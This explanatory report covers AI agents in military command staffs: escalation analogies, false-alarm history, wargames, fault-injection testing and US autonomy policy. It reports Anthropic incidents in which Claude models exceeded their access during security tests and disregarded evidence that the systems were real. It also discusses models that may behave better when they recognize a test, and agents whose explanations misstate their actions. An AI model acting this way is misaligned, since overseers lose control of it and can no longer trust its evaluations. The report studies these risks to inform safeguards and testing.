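An official of the SEC, the American market regulator, said prices fell 5% in five minutes. The fund was not the only cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it had sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts sold by long-term sellers by 2:45 p.m.

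At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause for the recovery. But the pause covered only the E-Mini, and while its price recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds briefly fell to a penny or less. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the wider rule that regulators then introduced. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

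*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that automated retaliation systems could escalate a conflict much as trading algorithms can drive a market crash. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls this risk "flash wars". The comparison supports the claim that ordinary rules can form a harmful loop. It is less helpful on how to stop one, because an exchange can halt all traders at once, but no operator has that power over two opposing armies. An army that pauses while its enemy continues may also lose aircraft on the ground, whereas a share price can recover in minutes.

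### Mistaking reality for an exercise

In 2026 AI models treated real computer systems as part of a simulation, the opposite of the mistake made in 1979, when a simulated attack looked real. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

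In its first report in July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what they had been told. But the September assessment found that the models had tended to dismiss or misinterpret strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. One model stopped when it realized its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. Another continued even when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

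Each incident involved a single model, and none involved a military opponent. In a simulated replay, newer models took harmful actions less often, but still in roughly 30% of runs. The incidents are relevant because armies hold exercises near rivals and practise on copies of their real networks. Army Cyber Command's agents, for example, start in an isolated test network. If an agent on such a network reached a rival's real system during an exercise, the rival would see an intrusion and could not tell that the agent's instructions described a drill.

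### Wargames with machines on both sides

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had. Giving a machine more control may make a threat more believable, but it also makes the threat harder to withdraw.

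The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. They called the study exploratory, and it predates today's language-model agents. It is evidence that the mechanism can occur in a game, but it does not estimate how often it would occur in a real crisis.

The AI players in League and Dawson's border-dispute game did not spiral into war when they set their own goals, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but the difference suggests that an agent's reaction factor may depend on its orders as much as on its model.

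### When faster information prevents a mistake

Speed helped spread the false alarms, but it also helped end them. In 1979 officers could compare the display with direct sensor data within a minute, and Brown concluded that the system "corrects errors" before they cascade. Without that data, the officers would have had to decide from the display alone.

The American warning system combines satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine with radars that track the missile. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences on possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980. They held the next level of conference only four times and never held the highest level, which includes the president.

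Two kinds of sensor can remove many false alarms if they fail independently. Suppose satellites raise 78 false alarms a year, the number of conferences held to assess possible threats in 1979, and a radar wrongly confirms one in 100. On average, fewer than one false alarm a year would get past both. But if both sets of data passed through the same faulty computer, the second sensor might add no protection. Agents that share a data feed have the same problem, because they also share its errors.

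Agents could extend these checks by searching exercise notices, weather records and satellite images in seconds. In the storm example, a weather report might have prevented the first mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational, but objects that AI might overlook things people grasp intuitively, inherit biases from its training data, or be vulnerable to enemy manipulation.

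The risk of an unintended conflict depends heavily on whether an army uses the time its agents save to check a warning or to respond sooner. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data. That made a false message less likely to trigger a visible alert.

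The historical record may still make the safeguards look better than they were. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's account, that the 1979 alarm could have ended worse if it had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### Hotlines and agreed limits

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other responds, but only if someone chooses to send the explanation and the recipient believes it. In Payne's nuclear tournament, no model ever told its opponent when a move had been accidental.

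Governments can misread messages as well as radar screens. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message in which Leonid Brezhnev called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". William Odom, a military aide in the White House, argued in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that the message was "not a serious communication" but the start of a propaganda campaign. The American reply called the Soviet claims "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about its tone. This dispute arose even though both governments had days to think and neither believed that missiles were on the way.

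A hotline also has to work faster than the exchange it is meant to stop. If leaders need 20 minutes to reach each other and both factors are 1.1, intensity rises by 21% in that time if each move takes ten minutes, but nearly sevenfold if each takes one minute. Rival states could agree in advance that certain incidents, such as a collision between drones, would trigger a short pause in which neither side moves forces closer. The pause would give leaders time to talk, as the five-second stop gave buyers time to return.

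Agreements about the AI itself would be harder to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Some states may also want automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike if nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with leaders was lost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

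Limits on visible actions are easier to check. States can give notice of exercises and keep drones a set distance from a border, and satellites or radar can detect many violations without anyone inspecting a model. In the storm example, the neighbouring army could deny jamming the post, but an army about to attack would deny it too. It would be more convincing if the neighbour switched off its radars for an hour, because that would leave its army exposed. The invented staff's agents would have to recognize this as restraint, and RAND expects machines to understand such signals badly.

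## How can such a system be tested and made to fail safely?

Testing each agent alone cannot show whether the whole system is safe, because many failures arise in the messages between agents. A headquarters can learn more by planting known errors in a copy of the system and tracing whether they reach the page the commander reads. Even after 300 successful runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, so the system also needs safeguards that limit the damage when an error gets through. The main American directive on military autonomy applies to weapons and largely leaves out software that only advises a commander.

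### Safe agents in an unsafe staff

In the misdated photograph example, the target agent would pass a test of its own work because its entry matched the report it received. The review agent would also pass if every test case had a correct date. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An agent's behaviour also depends on the messages it has already received, so it may act quite differently after ten rounds of work than on a fresh prompt.

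In their method, analysts start before any agent runs. They break the job into steps, look for places where one agent's failure would reach the others, and decide which errors would do the most harm. In the invented staff, they would focus on the fusion agent's sentence about the launchers, since everyone else depends on it. Testing then goes through four stages, each with a greater risk of real harm than the last. The examples and most of the gaps in the table come from applying the method to the invented staff.

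| Stage | Example from the invented staff | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | The agents work on short, made-up cases | Untidy reports and problems that build up over days |
| Sandbox | The full staff works on recorded data, cut off from real networks | Events that the recordings do not contain |
| Pilot | One headquarters uses the staff for a limited job, and officers check every page | Problems that the extra checking hides |
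| Full use with monitoring | Officers check a sample and investigate errors | Rare failures that nobody is looking for |

If a later stage contradicts an earlier one, Reid and colleagues want testers to find out why before going further. They also recommend running the same cases with a single agent and, where possible, a human team, since an error rate means little without a comparison.

The method was written for civilian organizations that control all their own agents. It leaves out adversaries, so an army would have to add them. It also leaves each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable, so someone with authority would have to set a limit on the number of wrongly chosen targets.

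### Planting a wrong date

A fault-injection test of the invented staff could use the drone's photograph of rocket launchers in the walled yard. The drone took it on Monday, and the launchers left on Tuesday. Testers copy the staff into a sandbox with the same models, prompts, tools and forms that the headquarters uses. They leave the correct date on the image file but change the fusion agent's outgoing message so that it places the launchers in the yard on Thursday.

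Testers run each case in three versions. The first has the false date. The second has the correct date, which shows what the agents would have done without the error. In the third, the launchers really are there on Thursday, so refusing because the evidence is old would be a mistake. Without this third version, a review agent that blocked every page would get a perfect score.

The testers record three things:

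- Adoption: which agents repeat the false date or do something that depends on it. If the supply agent reserves bombs only in the version with the false date, it has adopted the error even if it never mentions Thursday.
- Review: whether the review agent stops the page, passes it with a warning or passes it unchanged, and whether the coordinator keeps any warning.
- Correction: how long the error lasts after the testers send the true date. The clock stops only when no agent's current work depends on Thursday, so an agent that acknowledges the correction but leaves the bombs reserved has not recovered.

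Ordinary software can score the form fields and bookings. For free text, testers could use another language model as a judge, but Reid and colleagues advise comparing its verdicts with those of human readers, and repeating the comparison after any meaningful change to the system. They also warn that an agent's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. A review agent that writes "I verified the date" should therefore get credit only if the log shows it opened the photograph.

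The testers can then move the error to the target form or a shared database, or cut a link before the correction arrives. Message tracing and REPA, which measures how strongly each agent passes on a disturbance, could help them choose where to intervene.

### What 300 successful runs prove

Suppose the false date never gets past review in 300 independent runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit.

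| Runs with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit is weak for an error that could destroy a school, but because testers planted the error, the limit applies only to cases in which it is present. If one photograph in 50 arrives with a wrong date, a 1% failure rate means one flawed page for every 5,000 photographs. Without planting wrong dates, testers would need about 15,000 photographs to see 300 of them. These figures depend on a good estimate of how often real dates are wrong, and they cover no other kind of error.

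The runs must also be independent. Thirty repeats of each of ten cases make 300 runs, but the repeats resemble one another. If results within a case have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for effective votes gives 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to between 6% and 7%. Tests on 300 different yards, with different vehicles and reports, would give much better evidence than 300 tests on one yard.

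Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the tests produce no failures, the observed rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so the testers should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. With a factor of five, the 1% limit becomes 5%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and nobody has measured the right one for a military staff.

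### What the tests cannot cover

Testers must repeat much of their work when a new model is adopted. According to Reid and colleagues, even rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent that has to be tested. The Pentagon's policy is to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. That leaves enough time to run the agents, since 300 runs of ten minutes each take 50 hours on one copy of the system and less on several. Reading the logs takes longer, because one analyst spending half an hour on each would need nearly four working weeks.

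An enemy also makes average failure rates misleading. If the staff fails on one kind of decoy in a thousand, random testing will probably miss it, but an enemy who discovers that decoy can use it every day. An independent team should therefore search for the worst case. Reid and colleagues note that a development team's deadlines conflict with looking hard for faults.

Realistic combat data is scarce, and records of the last war may not reflect what happens in the next one. Testers can build a simulation, but the more detailed it is, the harder it is to match to a particular real setting. The official record may also be wrong, as it was for the school in Minab. A test that used that record as its answer key would have marked an agent down for objecting to the school as a target.

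Models may also recognize when they are being tested. A review agent may then check dates more carefully than usual, which would make good results weaker evidence about ordinary use. A headquarters could look for this by comparing logs from test and ordinary cases. If the agent opens the original photograph in 95% of test cases but only 40% of ordinary ones, the test results overstate its usual performance.

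Planting errors in everyday work would make tests harder to recognize, but it could put a false target in front of a real commander. In 1979, for example, NORAD's live screens mistakenly showed a simulated Soviet attack. A safer choice is a large exercise with realistic traffic, no connection to weapons, and software that removes every planted report at the end.

### Safeguards and what they cost

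Because testing is imperfect, the design has to assume that some wrong statements will get through. Using a mix of models and naming a safety lead can reduce their number, while other measures limit their effects.

Every claim could include its source, the time of the observation and the time of arrival, in fields that no agent can edit. Software could then print the age of the oldest evidence on the commander's page, which would have revealed how old Monday's photograph was. Filling in these fields would mean extra work for whoever reports from the field, and some sources are too secret to name on a shared network. Automatically rejecting old reports would also block true ones about launchers that have not moved, so a prominent warning may work better.

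Checking claims against the original data would catch more errors, including an agent's misreading of a photograph, but it takes time and communications capacity. A staff could reserve the full check for claims on which a strike depends and check only a sample of the rest.

Conventional software is better suited than language models to arithmetic and checking physical limits. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to explore routes, assess the situation and write a plan, and fixed rules to check the plan against hard constraints such as weapon range and ammunition. (This is a different Huang group from the one that planted faulty agents in teams.) The plan then runs in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important forces will move and uses those predictions to direct its fire.

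In the simulator, the IFPV system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. That baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from the checks. The opponent also suppressed the planned attacks 31.8% more than a traditional rule-based validator did. The researchers treat this as a sign of a stricter test, but the opponent may be harder to beat without being more realistic.

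A simulator also uses the positions it receives, whether or not they are correct. If the invented staff reports launchers in an empty yard, the simulated aircraft will destroy launchers that do not exist and the plan will look successful. A simulator can show that a plan is feasible, but somebody still has to check the facts the plan relies on.

Limits on authority work best when access controls enforce them. In Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, models that had been told they were offline still went online. The force agent's account could let it read the list of aircraft but not book one. This slows the system, because a person has to make each booking. If the list of required approvals grows too long, the commander may also start signing without reading.

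Each agent needs its own rule for how to pause safely when a link fails. The target agent should stop proposing strikes, but a supply agent that stopped all deliveries would leave units without fuel. It could continue the last approved schedule for a fixed time, say 12 hours, and make no new commitments. An enemy who learns that jamming freezes the target agent has an extra reason to jam, so the commander needs people who can continue its work. The agents also need a rule for restarting. Delayed reports arrive together, so the agents should check their dates before using them.

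Officers can take over from the agents only if they still know how to do the job. An exercise with the agents switched off would test whether they do. They would also need readable records. If the current picture of the enemy exists only in the agents' memory, officers would have to rebuild it from scratch. Exporting it every hour in a readable form would limit the loss to an hour of updates. Keeping enough trained officers to take over reduces the staff savings that made the agents attractive.

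### Which rules cover advice?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that designs for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control of every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst's reading that a person must decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

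A staff of agents that writes options for a commander falls largely outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The best-known military uses of language models are therefore those the directive covers least. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

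The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. In June, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what it would do if the revision shortened testing.

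NSPM-11 applies to AI throughout national security, so it covers advisory systems as well as weapons. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and it ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, but it sets no acceptable error rate or required number of tests. It also orders faster adoption, as does the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

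The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027, and assess its major systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so Maven easily qualifies, but a planning tool for one small headquarters might not.

The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require new policy for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. It names operational planning and target development, which would cover most of the invented staff. The policy would have to include audit trails, testing proportionate to the risk, and procedures for quickly refielding systems after a change of model. Air & Space Forces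 Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, calling this a "big change".

The Senate committee's draft is more specific about safeguards. It would require a way to return to manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Pentagon would also have to study how AI affects essential military skills. Its operational testing office would have to test these systems against adaptive adversaries, though this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

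| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update due in September 2026 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons |
| NSPM-11 | In force since June 2026 | All national security AI, including advice, in general terms |
| Defence act for 2026 | Law | Waivers for weapons, and assessment of major AI systems of any kind |
| House committee draft for 2027 | Not law as of mid-October 2026 | Weapons, and software that advises on the use of force |
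| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Not law as of mid-October 2026 | Autonomous weapons and military AI |

The full House passed its version of the bill 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, so the final wording may differ from both.

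### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Senate draft would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 already includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

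Some earlier commitments also covered the advice behind that decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. A 2024 American framework contained a similar rule, but NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum it accompanied, along with that memorandum's associated guidance. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it calls for may.

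In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement and the 2022 pledge are political commitments with no inspections. The 2024 statement also covers only the decision itself, so a leader who personally ordered a launch because of a false warning written by agents would still comply with it.
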